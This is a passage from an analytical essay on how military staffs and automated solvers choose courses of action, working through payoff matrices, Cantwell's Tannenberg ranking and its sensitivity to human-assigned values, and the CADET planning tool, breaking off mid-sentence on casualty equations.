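# Human Judgement and Automated Solvers in Military Course-of-Action Planning: Who Sets the Values and Who Checks Them

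## How a military plan is chosen and what a solver needs from people

Military course-of-action planning is the work a headquarters does between receiving a mission and issuing orders for it. The staff draws up several candidate plans, called courses of action (COAs), tests them against what the enemy might do, and recommends one to the commander. Planners call their own side Blue and the enemy Red.

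Military staffs have long chosen plans by drawing on experience and arguing over a map, and software now does part of this work. A simulator plays out a plan and reports the result. A solver computes the best plan, or the best mix of plans, from the options and values it is given. Both rely on numbers and rules that people supply, such as how much holding a bridge is worth, how often a missile hits, and what the enemy commander wants. These inputs shape the recommendation as much as the mathematics does, and the mathematics cannot show whether they are right.

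### From mission to order

American ground forces plan through the military decision-making process (MDMP). The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists its seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and orders production. The manuals around the process keep changing, as when the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) took over the planning chapters of an older field manual. The steps have hardly changed since 1950, according to *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003), a monograph by an Army officer. In January 2026, the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a lessons paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), still called the MDMP the primary planning process for division staffs, and added that divisions struggle to staff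 their planning cells. Joint headquarters, which combine several services, follow much the same sequence. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) judged the basic activities similar across the services, under different names.

When a mission arrives, the staff first works out how much time it has. The headquarters keeps about a third of that time and leaves the rest to the units below it. The staff then does mission analysis, in which it identifies what the order requires, what facts it has, what assumptions it is making, and what the enemy can do. As part of this analysis, the intelligence officer develops the Red plans that Blue will plan against.

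In COA development, planners sketch each plan on a map, including Red's forces, and estimate whether Blue has enough strength at each point of contact. The guide gives them minimum ratios: 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one, 18 to 1 for the lead element of a penetration, and 1 to 3 for a deliberate defense. These ratios are rougher than they look. To support the last one, the guide gives a defender "over a 51% probability" of beating an attacker about three times as strong, which is little better than even odds, and it calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best". *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* (Pires, Lusiani and Shawlinski) treats the doctrinal assessment as a starting point and recommends a fuller comparison of the two forces.

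A plan goes forward if it passes five screening tests. It must be feasible with the available resources, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable (it solves the problem legally and ethically), distinguishable from the other plans, and complete.

Course-of-action (COA) analysis usually means a war game. The staff gathers at a map or screen and plays turns, each with an action, a reaction and a counteraction. If Blue is attacking, Blue moves, the intelligence officer responds for Red, and Blue then adjusts its move. The leader rules on what happened, often using a "correlation of forces and means" calculator, which estimates casualties from each side's combat power. The leader must still judge the effects of morale, weather and the civilian population.

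This arrangement favors Blue. Blue's planners revise their move after seeing Red's, and even when Blue is defending and Red has the counteraction, the guide tells the intelligence officer not to improve Red's plan. The guide describes the aim as getting Blue's own units to work together, and the arrangement makes sense for that purpose. But it makes the war game a weak estimate of how a plan would fare against an enemy who adapts.

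At the end of COA development, the commander can reject every plan or combine parts of several into a new one. The staff compares plans with each other only after the wargame, scoring them against the commander's criteria in a decision matrix. The commander then approves one. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) defers to joint and service doctrine as the authoritative sources for planning. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, joint doctrine has been official advice since 2019, with the commander's judgement "paramount in all situations".

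### A game with two plans a side

In 1954 Colonel Oliver Haywood, drawing on work he had done at the Air War College, argued that this procedure resembles a two-person zero-sum game, meaning a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Cantwell took the idea up half a century later and explained it with a small table:

| | Red plan 1 | Red plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue plan A** | 4 | −3 |
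| **Blue plan B** | −2 | 5 |

Each cell in this payoff matrix holds a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for Blue under one pair of Blue and Red plans. If Blue picks plan A and Red picks plan 2, Blue loses 3 and Red gains 3.

The easiest check is for dominance. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the opponent does and better in at least one case, so Blue can drop the dominated plan. If row B were (3, −4), A would beat B in both columns and Blue would choose A. With the table's actual values, A is better against Red's plan 1 and B is better against plan 2, so Blue cannot eliminate either.

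A cautious commander might next apply maximin, the rule of choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. A's worst outcome is −3 and B's is −2, so Blue would choose B. Red, reasoning the same way, would choose plan 1, where Blue can gain at most 4, over plan 2, where Blue can gain 5. Together these choices give Blue −2. But a Blue commander who expects plan 1 would switch to A and gain 4. Red would then switch to plan 2, Blue would return to B, and Red would return to plan 1. No pair of plans is therefore an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone.

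The way out is a mixed strategy: Blue chooses between the plans at random, with set probabilities, so that Red cannot predict the choice. Suppose Blue plays A with probability p. Its average payoff is then

- 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2 if Red plays plan 1
- −3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 8p if Red plays plan 2

The first expression rises with p and the second falls. Blue's guaranteed average is the lower of the two, so it is highest where they cross. Setting 6p − 2 equal to 5 − 8p gives p = 1/2, so Blue should play each plan half the time, for a value of 1. The same algebra shows that Red should play plan 1 with probability 4/7. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium.

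The value of 1 is an average, and a commander usually fights a given battle once. With both sides at equilibrium, Blue ends up in one of the two losing cells exactly half the time. The mixed strategy protects Blue from having its choice predicted, which is why Cantwell connects it to secrecy, espionage and deception.

If someone on the staff raises the −3 to 0, perhaps because the losses in that cell look easier to replace than they did yesterday, the second expression becomes 5 − 5p. The crossing point moves to p = 7/11, and the value rises to 20/11, or about 1.82. Blue should now play A about 64 percent of the time. The effect is larger for a commander who wants one plan and uses maximin. The worst case for A is now 0, better than B's −2, so revising one cell changes the recommendation from B to A, even if nothing on the ground has changed.

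These numbers must also be cardinal, meaning they measure how far apart the outcomes are, because a ranking of the four cells would not determine the probabilities.

### Where people come in

In that example, the solver only found where two lines cross. People supplied everything else, as they do in larger problems.

| Input | Who usually supplies it | In the two-by-two example |
|---|---|---|
| Plans considered | The planning team, within the commander's guidance | The two rows |
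| Payoffs | No fixed owner; in practice the commander, or planners reading the commander's intent | The four numbers |
| Weights on criteria | The commander, often from a draft by the chief of staff | Out of sight: how many casualties a day's delay is worth, already folded into each number |
| Capability data | Specialists in fires, logistics, engineering and so on for Blue; the intelligence officer for Red | The estimates behind each number |
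| Adversary model (what Red wants, knows and can do) | The intelligence officer | The two columns, and the assumption that Red wants the exact opposite of what Blue wants |
| Simulator's rules | Developers, usually outside the headquarters | None here; in a larger problem they generate the payoffs |
| Acceptance of the result | The commander | Whether to let a random draw choose the plan |

A solver first needs people to supply the plans, and staffs have a poor record of producing them. The National Research Council, summarizing a 1993 review of hundreds of studies and reports, described planners who often did not produce several options, left their assumptions undocumented, and skipped the war game or ran it superficially. When staffs did produce three plans, people sometimes called them the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". Research suggests that experienced decision makers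 normally settle on the first workable option and look for another only if it fails, and the review did not regard that as necessarily bad. But a solver needs distinct plans to choose between. It would eliminate the throw-away at once as a dominated row, and the look-alike barely differs from the best, so only one real plan is left. The evidence is old, but a staff that still had these habits would bring the same problems to its use of a solver.

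Payoffs have the opposite problem. Every solver needs them, but the MDMP does not naturally produce them. Cantwell found in 2003 that doctrine had no method for assigning a number to the outcome of an encounter. When nobody is responsible for setting payoffs, people tend to use whatever is easy to measure. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against this kind of reliance on metrics and points to Robert McNamara's "body count" in Vietnam. A solver told to maximize enemy deaths could have calculated correctly and still optimized for the wrong goal.

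Much capability data is factual, but using it can still involve a judgement about the adversary. The U.S. Army's 2020 guide, for example, gives typical frontages, depths and artillery norms for "Soviet style" units. A planner who copies those figures into a model of some other army is assuming that it follows similar norms, even though the planner appears only to be looking up data.

The adversary model begins with a list of what Red might do, and that list is often short. *Planning and Orders Production*, in its 2024 edition, outlines an analysis of the most likely and the most dangerous enemy plans. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an article on AI in planning, objects that staffs often stop there and miss the enemy's other options. A payoff matrix built from those two plans has only two columns for Red, and maximin protects Blue only against the plans in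 the matrix. If Red has a third plan that gives Blue −1 whichever way Blue goes, Blue's guaranteed average falls from 1 to −1, and no analysis of the first two columns would have revealed this.

When a simulator produces the payoffs, they also depend on judgements made outside the headquarters. Smith, Sprinkle and colleagues (2015), in *“Fixing” the Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, described a prototype planning tool called MP-CAT, which joined a map-based planning interface to OneSAF, an existing Army simulation, and to software that measures results. The staff draws the plans and picks the performance measures, such as combat power or ammunition remaining. OneSAF then simulates the battle using rules its developers wrote. The prototype simulated a 20-minute battalion engagement in under two minutes. Smith and colleagues estimated that a reasonably experienced staff needs about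 an hour to set up, war-game and record one plan. They had no measured comparison of staffs working with and without the tool, so the gain in speed is plausible but the effect on the quality of plans is unknown.

A staff that wants to question the simulation's rules may not have the people to do it. The Army's guide lists the scarcity of modeling tools and expertise as a drawback of the technique. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models to make staff wargaming faster, deeper and more rigorous. If a language model also determines who wins an engagement, the rules could be even harder to inspect, because they may not be written down.

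Someone then has to accept the answer. Smith and colleagues built MP-CAT to show the plans side by side and leave the weighing to the commander. It does not add up its measures and name a winner, because they feared "decision complacency". This leaves the weights in the commander's head, where no one can examine them. With a tool that does name a winner, the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants officers to train against this bias in simulation-supported planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection.

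### A wrong sum and a wrong number

Cantwell's monograph contains a small solver error. He found Blue's mix by drawing two lines on a graph and reading off where they crossed, which he put at approximately 52 percent A and 48 percent B. The algebra gives 50 and 50. At 52 percent, Blue's guaranteed average is 0.84 instead of 1, because Red can answer with plan 2. This slip in a teaching example is easy to catch, because anyone with the four numbers can redo the calculation by hand, and comparing the result with a second program's would reveal the error immediately.

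Running a second solver does not catch a wrong value in the table. Suppose the correct value was −3 and the staff entered 0. The solver returns 7/11 and predicts an average of 1.82, and any other solver that works correctly will give the same answer from the same table. Yet if Red works out what Blue is doing and plays plan 2 every time, Blue's true average is −1/11. If Red sticks to its equilibrium mix for the true table, Blue still averages 1, as it would have without the error. The damage therefore depends on the opponent as well as on the size of the error, and one good result in the field does not show that the number was right.

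Recomputation cannot reach this kind of mistake. Three other checks can get at parts of it.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. If the doubtful cell is x, Blue's best share for plan A is 7/(11 − x) for any x between −5 and 0. Across that range the share runs from about 44 to 64 percent, and the value of the game from about 0.63 to 1.82. That is a moderate change for a commander who will randomize, but for one who will pick a single plan by maximin, the choice depends on whether x is above or below −2. A staff that cannot tell −3 from −1 should therefore not present either plan as the safer one. The analysis identifies the number worth arguing about but does not settle the argument, and it covers only the numbers that somebody thought to vary.

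Verification, validation and accreditation is the formal review of a model. Verification checks whether the developers built the model as specified, validation checks whether it matches the world well enough for its intended use, and accreditation is the official approval for that use. Validation can catch a bad hit probability or an unrealistic movement rule, because reviewers can compare the model with firing trials and past battles. It is much less useful for checking payoffs, because no trial can show that a bridge is worth 4.

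A red team is a group of people whose job is to attack a plan or its assumptions from the opponent's point of view. The intelligence officer who plays Red in the war game, by contrast, works from an enemy plan that the staff has already adopted. The U.S. Army's guide describes red team members as an independent analytical capability and says they should challenge facts and assumptions throughout planning, but it includes them in the war game only "if available". They are the most likely to ask whether Red wants the opposite of what Blue wants, or to propose a third enemy option that the staff left out.

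## The Tannenberg matrix: a staff officer assigns every value

Under American doctrine in the early 1950s, a commander was to pick the course of action with the best prospects against everything the enemy was capable of doing. This amounts to maximin, and Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, used that equivalence to compare the doctrine with John von Neumann's theory of games. A commander who instead plans against what he thinks the enemy intends to do gains more if he is right but can lose badly if he is wrong. Haywood called the doctrine conservative and thought game theory could show how much risk a commander took on by departing from it.

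He worked through two battles of the Second World War. In one, the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in 1943, General George Kenney had to choose whether to concentrate his search aircraft on the northern or the southern route of a Japanese convoy. The payoff was the number of days his bombers could expect to attack the convoy. Searching north gave two days whichever way the convoy went. Searching south gave three days if the convoy went south and one if it went north. Searching north was the maximin choice, and Kenney made it.

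Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, reported that facts revealed long afterwards bear on the core of the paper. According to Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, the Americans had learned the convoy's starting point, destination and date from radio intercepts. A commander with that information already knows a good deal about what the enemy intends, so the battle is a weaker case of planning on capabilities alone than it first seemed, though the idea itself has held up better.

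Its payoffs are still unusually good, because an air staff can estimate days of bombing from weather and flying distance, and the step from one day to two is the same size as the step from two to three. Most plans have no such unit, and Haywood did not settle how a staff should measure what he called the military worth of an outcome. In 2003 Cantwell proposed a ten-step method for doing so, which he demonstrated on the Tannenberg campaign of August 1914.

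### Putting 24 outcomes in order

In East Prussia a German army faced two Russian armies, Rennenkampf's First in the north and Samsonov's Second in the south, with a belt of lakes between them. The Russians might have overwhelmed the Germans if they had combined, but while they were apart the Germans had a chance to beat one and then the other.

Cantwell gave the Germans four plans and the Russians six, which makes 24 pairings. The planner starts by choosing the German plan most likely to bring decisive victory and ranking the other three behind it (steps 1 and 2). Within each German plan, he ranks the six Russian replies from best to worst for Germany (step 3), and he labels every pairing a win, an even result or a loss (step 4). He then gives the best pairing a 24 and numbers the other wins down from there (steps 5 and 6). He gives the worst pairing a 1, numbers the other losses up from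 there, and gives the even results the remaining numbers (steps 7 to 9). Step 10 only copies the table into its usual order.

The result is below. To "fix" an enemy is to pin him in place while the main attack goes in elsewhere.

| German plan | Russians attack north, unaided | Attack south, unaided | Attack both, separately | Attack north, fix south | Attack south, fix north | Defend in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
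| **Attack north, fix south** | 24 | 23 | 22 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| **Attack south, fix north** | 16 | 17 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| **Defend in place** | 13 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| **Fall back and defend on the Vistula** | 21 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 18 |

Ranks 16 to 24 are wins, 12 to 15 are even and 1 to 11 are losses. Cantwell acknowledges that the ranks come from mission analysis, meaning the commander's reading of the situation, and not from a simulator, firing table or casualty estimate. Here one officer played the commander, the staff and the Russians.

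He does give reasons for the rows. An attack in the north would use Germany's interior lines, the short routes inside the enemy's arc that let an army strike one opponent and then turn on the other. A retreat to the Vistula would shorten the front behind a river and free troops for the war against France. An attack in the south would pull troops away from a Russian army that had just won at Gumbinnen and was still advancing. But he doesn't discuss most of the 24 pairings, so a reader can follow why one row beats another but not why a particular cell is a 3.

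The table also contains an error. At step 3, Cantwell ranked the Russian northern attack with a fixed south as better for Germany than its mirror image when the Germans attack south. The finished matrix reverses that order, giving the two cells values of 7 and 8. Nobody corrected the error before the matrix was solved and published, but the solution shows why it doesn't affect the published answer.

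### The solution

The Vistula plan beats both the southern attack and the defense in place in every column, so dominance eliminates those two rows, along with the 7 and 8 in them. The fourth column is better for Russia than any of the first three. That leaves two German plans against three Russian ones.

Let p be the probability of attacking in the north. The German average is then

- 3p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 7p against a northern attack that fixes the south
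- 15p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 6p against a southern attack that fixes the north
- 2p + 18(1 − p) = 18 − 16p against a defense in depth

The first two lines cross at p = 1/13, where both equal 123/13, or 9.462. The third is higher there, about 16.8, so the Russians would not choose it. The Germans should defend on the Vistula 12 times in 13 and attack in the north once. This time Cantwell's computation is correct. He got the same result by running the full matrix through GAMS, a general optimization program, using a file that an instructor at the staff college had written.

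The answer is harder to interpret. He takes the 1/13 as advice about deception, not as a suggestion that a general draw lots. In his view, the Germans should make the Russians fear an attack in the north while preparing the river line. That is sensible, but it is his military interpretation. Under the solution itself, the Germans would actually attack in the north once in 13 times. He also concedes that battles, unlike convoys and flights, seldom repeat under the same conditions. Haywood had likewise expected mixed strategies to be most useful to small units.

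The value of 9.462 is also easy to misread. It falls among the losses on Cantwell's own labels, although a positive number in a zero-sum game looks like a German gain. Zero has no meaning on a scale of ranks, so the sign does not show who is winning.

### Ranks are not distances

The ranks are ordinal, meaning that they only put the outcomes in order. Cantwell cites von Neumann, by way of Haywood's student thesis, for the view that labels such as "good", "fair" and "defeat" are enough to organize the analysis. That is true for dominance and maximin, which depend only on which value is larger. But a mixed strategy needs cardinal values, because results such as the 12/13 depend on how much larger one value is than another.

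Adding 10 to every rank from 10 upward does not change the order of the 24 outcomes, so the new table is as faithful to the officer's judgement as the old one. But it raises the share for the northern attack from 8 percent to 33 percent.

A little algebra shows how far this can go. Write a, b, c and d for the values of the cells ranked 3, 9, 10 and 15. As long as the defense-in-depth column stays out of play, the share for the attack is

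(c − b) / [(c − b) + (d − a)]

With the published ranks, this share is 1/(1 + 12). The ranks 9 and 10 lie between 3 and 15, so the gap c − b is always smaller than the gap d − a, and the share is always below one half. (If the last column comes into play, it only lowers the share.) Widening the gap between the values ranked 9 and 10 can bring the share as close to one half as one likes. The staff work behind this matrix therefore justifies saying that the Vistula is the maximin plan and should be chosen more often than the attack, but it does not justify the figure of 92 percent.

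The problem comes from the gap between two German losses on the Vistula, ranked 10 and 9. The method places neighboring ranks one apart, so it cannot record whether the two losses differed by a few miles of riverbank or by an army corps.

Changing the order has a larger effect. The northern attack scores 3 and 2 in two columns, which are among the lowest scores in the table. Another officer might have judged those two fights to be stalemates and given each a 14.

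| Change to the matrix | Attack north | Attack south | Vistula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Add 10 to every rank from 10 up | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Raise only the 2 to 14 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Raise only the 3 to 14 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Raise both to 14 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two revised opinions turn "nearly always retreat" into "always attack". The new 14s tie with an existing 14, which the method does not allow, but the tie does not cause the reversal. If the planner re-ranks all 24 cells and puts these two at the bottom of the even results, the attack's share is still 91 or 100 percent, depending on which of the two he puts lower.

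The third row of that table shows how sensitivity analysis can mislead a staff that varies one cell at a time. The staff would find that changing the 2 makes no difference and would probably stop arguing about it. But once the 3 has been raised, the value in that same cell determines whether the Germans attack two times in five or every time.

Cantwell also uses the gaps between scores to estimate the value of intelligence. The Vistula plan scores 9 if the Russians attack in the south and 18 if they defend in depth, and he uses the difference to guide how much a commander should spend on finding out which they will do. Adding 10 to the upper ranks, as before, increases the difference from 9 to 19 with no change in anyone's opinion. The comparison also ignores whether the information would change the plan, which is what makes it valuable. Learning that the Russians would defend in depth would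 not change the plan, because the Vistula is already the best reply. Learning that they would attack in the south would be worth more, because the Germans could switch to the northern attack and raise their score from 9 to 15.

*The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level* (Lunde, 2020), another monograph from the same Army school, still uses rank-ordered payoffs, this time for Washington's New Jersey campaign of 1777. Ranks do no harm where the planner only eliminates dominated plans or looks for an equilibrium without randomizing, and Lunde mostly uses them that way. He also reports an objection from critics of game theory, that an analyst can change the values until they give the result he wants. Cantwell, by contrast, believed his method would make a bias toward one plan obvious, and quoted the Army's field manual on staffs whose "subjective conclusions are presented as objective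 results of quantifiable analysis". The bias might be obvious to someone watching the staff rank the outcomes, but a reader who sees only the finished table can't tell a biased 3 from any other 3.

### The Germans attacked in the south

The Germans used neither plan in the solver's mix. They left a thin screen facing Rennenkampf, attacked Samsonov in the south and destroyed his army. The southern attack scores below the Vistula defense in every column of this matrix, so the solver gave it no weight.

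Cantwell argues that the plan worked because the Russians in the north failed to press their advantage, as some historians hold, and that a Russian advance there would have made the southern attack impossible. The plan's success can be consistent with the matrix. If the best-fitting column is the one in which Samsonov attacks without help, the southern attack scores 17, which Cantwell labelled a win. The Vistula option scores 20 in the same column, but nobody can test whether that score was right because that battle was never fought.

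Maximin guards against the worst case, so one success by a bolder player does not show that caution was mistaken.

Both replies are fair, but if the German victory in the south does not count against the matrix, a defeat there would not have supported it. A single campaign cannot validate the matrix's 24 numbers, because 23 of them describe battles that never happened.

### What a retreat would cost at home

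Cantwell notes that his values cover only physical effects on the opposing force, and that political pressure made a withdrawal to the Vistula extremely undesirable for Germany. Leaving out that pressure partly explains why the solver's plan differs from the real one. Because of the omission, he thought it reasonable to run the solver on the full matrix instead of the reduced one. But restoring the deleted rows does not make the values reflect political pressure. The Vistula plan still scores better than two of the other three plans in every column, and GAMS gave those two a probability of zero.

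Accounting for the drawback of holding the Vistula would lower the values in that row. If ranks are treated as distances for the sake of argument, subtracting 4 from each cell in the row removes the northern attack from the solution, which becomes attacking south 57 percent of the time and holding the Vistula 43 percent. The southern attack enters the mix once the deduction passes about 2.3. A modest allowance for a drawback that the author described but left out therefore moves the plan Germany used from no weight in the solution to the largest weight.

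After one reasonable change elsewhere in the table, the transposed 7 and 8 affect the result, which dominance had previously prevented. Correcting the transposition lowers the southern attack's share from 57 percent to 49.

Political damage also weakens the zero-sum assumption, since a retreat may hurt a government at home without helping the enemy by the same amount. Cantwell accepts that two sides can judge the same outcome differently. After the 1991 Gulf War, the allies considered their objectives met, while Saddam Hussein considered his survival in power a victory. Cantwell defends the assumption by arguing that at the tactical level one side's loss directly benefits the other. That is probably close enough for two brigades fighting over a ridge, but Tannenberg also involved a province and a second front in France.

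### Asking people for distances

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had a way to get cardinal values, usually called the lottery method. The analyst offers the commander a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability u and the worst otherwise, then adjusts u until the commander has no preference. That u is the guaranteed outcome's value on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

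Using Cantwell's ranks as cardinal values implies preferences that nobody asked about. Rank 10 lies 9/23 of the way from 1 to 24, which implies that the German commander would be indifferent between that losing fight on the Vistula and a gamble with a 39 percent chance of the best possible victory and a 61 percent chance of the worst possible defeat. A real commander might accept that gamble, or he might want an 80 percent chance of victory.

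Fox (2015), in *An Alternative Approach to the Lottery Method in Utility Theory*, agrees that mixed strategies need cardinal payoffs but says the lottery questions can be tedious. He replaces them with Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare outcomes two at a time and state as a ratio how strongly they prefer one to the other. A calculation then turns the ratios into weights. Whether this saves labor depends on the size of the table. Comparing all 24 Tannenberg cells in pairs takes 276 judgements, against 22 lottery questions. A staff could first rank the outcomes, use dominance to reduce the table to six cells, and then make only 15 comparisons.

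The two methods also measure slightly different things. The lottery method has people choose between gambles, and a mixed strategy is itself a gamble. A person's statement that one outcome is "strongly" preferable to another may not reflect the risks they would take to get it. Fox is considering repeated games, where averages matter more and the difference may be less of a problem.

Both methods assume that the person whose preferences are needed can be questioned, but Red's leader cannot. In *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use*, Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest (2018) therefore had an expert on deterrence policy at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory answer as if he were Red's leader. Their model follows a Red attack on an ally of Blue through successive decisions, at which Red can send more troops, fire a tactical nuclear weapon or back down. Red aims to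 limit military casualties, loss of credibility at home, loss of credibility abroad and the risk of nuclear escalation, and the model does not assume that Red wants the opposite of what Blue wants.

The weights come from the expert's answers. He was indifferent between a moderate loss of domestic credibility, scored 0.5, and 12,500 Red casualties. Casualties are scaled so that 100,000 counts as 1, so domestic credibility has a quarter of the weight of casualties (0.125 divided by 0.5). He equated the worst loss of world credibility with 20,000 casualties and the risk of escalation with 30,000, giving ratios of 0.2 and 0.3. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.571 for casualties, 0.171 for escalation, 0.143 for domestic credibility and 0.114 for world credibility.

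Unlike the ranks in the Tannenberg matrix, each of these weights can be traced to a question and an answer, so a second expert can say which answer he disputes. But the weights are still one man's guesses about someone else's priorities. Edmunds and colleagues call them the most speculative parameters in the model, and built it to let an analyst vary any of its 80 variables, up to three at a time. At one decision point, where Red's attack has stalled after a partial Blue mobilization, some combinations of the other weights lead Red to use a nuclear weapon if the weight on escalation is 0, but none do if it is 0.25. The expert's weight was 0.171, between the two, and would have been 0.29 if he had equated escalation with 60,000 casualties instead of 30,000.

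They therefore report results over the whole range of weights, counting the share of combinations in which each Red choice comes out best. In a later phase of the war, if Blue promises never to use nuclear weapons first, the region where Red backs down shrinks by about 8 percent. Reporting the whole range is sounder than presenting a guess as a single number. But counting combinations treats them all as equally likely, which is another assigned value, and an odd choice if the expert knows anything about Red.

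### Scores that experts dispute

Sometimes the experts are available but disagree. For years, the U.S. Army compared forces using a method called WEI-WUV, after its two sets of scores. The method multiplies the number of each weapon by a score for that weapon and a weight for its category, then adds the results. It has fallen into disrepute because the scores are subjective and a plain sum ignores how weapons work together. Ben-Haim (2018), in *WEI-WUV for Assessing Force Effectiveness*, asked whether any part of the method could be saved.

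He uses info-gap analysis to calculate how wrong the scores could be before the decision changes, because nobody knows how wrong they actually are. He compared three forces using scores from a 1988 Congressional Budget Office report, in which an AH-64 attack helicopter rates 1.77 and the older AH-1S rates 1.00. The force with newer tanks and helicopters ranked first, a mixed force second, and the force with older models third. He then assumed that every score and weight was off by the same percentage, each in whichever direction hurt the leading force most. The ranking held for errors of up to about 22 percent.

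The method was more fragile if the plain sum itself was wrong. An unknown interaction among weapons, equal to 7 percent of the average total, was enough to reverse the order of the newest force and the mixed one.

Ben-Haim concludes that the ranking is usable if experts differ by about 25 percent on the scores and unusable if they differ by 50. Accepting 25 percent is generous, because it exceeds the 22 percent threshold, so an unlucky combination of errors within the disputed range could flip the result. Still, a threshold gives a staff a definite question to settle. Two officers who disagree about what a helicopter is worth may well agree that their values are less than a fifth apart.

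If every cell in the Tannenberg matrix might be off by some number of ranks, the Vistula stays the maximin plan until the error reaches 2.5. At that point its worst case could fall from 9 to 6.5, and the worst case of defending in place could rise from 4 to 6.5. A staff confident of its rankings to within two places can therefore rely on the maximin choice. The 12/13 has no such margin, because it can change even when every cell keeps its rank.

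### Who could have objected to the 3

Cantwell says that most staffs find it hard to agree on the effects of each encounter, but that the ranking can go ahead without every member's agreement. He counts the discussion as one of the benefits, but the matrix doesn't record it. Someone reading the matrix later can't tell a value the whole staff accepted from one the commander imposed over two objections.

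In a present-day headquarters, several people would have grounds to challenge particular cells. The 3 depends on the Russians being able to attack in the north while pinning the Germans in the south, with a belt of lakes between the Russian armies. The intelligence officer would be the person to question whether they could coordinate this. The low scores for the southern attack depend partly on how fast Germany could shift troops between fronts, which the officers who plan movement and supply could assess. A red team, if the headquarters has one, could ask to add a seventh Russian course of action to the matrix.

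Nobody on that list would be expected to catch some of the other errors. The commander and the government above him should decide how much weight to give the political damage of a retreat, and a staff that has heard nothing from them will tend to leave it out, as happened here. It takes someone trained in operations research to spot that ranks have been confused with distances, an error that affects every cell without making any single cell look wrong.

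Even the right person to check a score needs to see the reasoning behind it. An intelligence officer shown only a 3 can do no more than propose a different number. If the cell came with a sentence of explanation and the range of scores that people had proposed, he could challenge the reasoning, and the staff could run the solver on both ends of the range. The extra runs would take little time, since GAMS solved this matrix in 0.031 seconds in 2003.

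## CADET and RAID: expert rules inside a battle planner

The Tannenberg matrix held 24 assigned values, all visible on one page. Software that plans a battle for a whole brigade needs far more, and most of them are in rules that its users seldom read. Two American research systems from around 2000 show how such rules work. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, turned a sketched plan into a detailed timetable. RAID, the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making program, predicted an enemy's next moves during a street battle and suggested responses. Alexander Kott worked on both systems and, with colleagues, tested them against human staffs.

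### From a sketch to 500 tasks

A commander's plan often reaches the staff as a marked map and a short written statement. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a handful of officers who then spend two to eight hours working out which unit moves when, by what route and with how much fuel, and how the enemy will respond. They record this in a synchronization matrix, a timetable with time periods across the top and functions such as maneuver and logistics down the side. CADET took over this step. *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd) reports that the Carnegie Group, a software company, began building it in 1996 with small-business research money.

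The user entered the commander's plan in a form CADET could process. A typical input had 5 to 50 units, 50 to 500 map features such as boundaries and passable routes, and 2 to 20 large tasks, including actions the planner expected the enemy to take. Each unit had a strength, such as 0.80 for a Red tank company in a sample input. If the user left an attribute blank, CADET filled in a default.

The rest came from a knowledge base, a set of rules that the developers wrote with help from experienced planners. Each type of task had rules for splitting it into smaller tasks, choosing a unit, finding a route, and estimating time, ammunition and losses. To lay a minefield with artillery, for example, the program looked for a gun unit, preferably one belonging to the division, and moved it to the nearest point within range. It then calculated the duration by dividing the number of rounds needed by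 the number of howitzers times their rate of fire. The number of rounds depended on the minefield's density, which another rule set according to the minefield's purpose. Unlike the rate of fire, which is a fact about the gun, the density needed to stop an enemy is an expert's judgement.

CADET expanded the plan 10 to 20 tasks at a time, starting with the most urgent and most tightly constrained, and scheduled each batch before starting the next. It produced up to 500 tasks in about 20 seconds on a laptop. If two tasks needed the same unit at the same time, the program completed the plan and highlighted the conflict rather than backing up to try again, because the developers had found that officers often knew a way around such problems or would accept the risk.

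Enemy reactions came from the same set of rules. When one Blue unit passes through the lines of another, both make good artillery targets. The rule for this task therefore searched for Red guns within range and, if it found any, added a Red bombardment 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. The bombardment triggered another rule, which added Blue tasks to find the guns and fire back. The chain stopped there because the developers had found that going deeper added detail without making the plan more useful.

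CADET compared no alternatives and had no payoffs to maximize, so it was not a solver in the strict sense, unlike later systems that search for plans by simulating battles. Kott and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a rule might produce a Red reaction that would be suicidal in the circumstances. A competent enemy would do something else, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong.

Afterwards the user could edit any entry in the matrix, or change the original sketch and run the program again. A point-and-click tool also let officers without programming skills add or overwrite many of the rules. Users could step through the expansion about ten tasks at a time and intervene, but most did this only a few times before they trusted the program and let it run to the end. This saved time, but they lost their best chance to question a rule as the program applied it.

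### Losses that officers would believe

CADET's loss estimates started from equations in a 1990 book on battle casualties by Trevor Dupuy. Let R be the defender's strength, multiplied by a terrain factor and a factor for defensive posture, and divided by the attacker's strength. The program then computed

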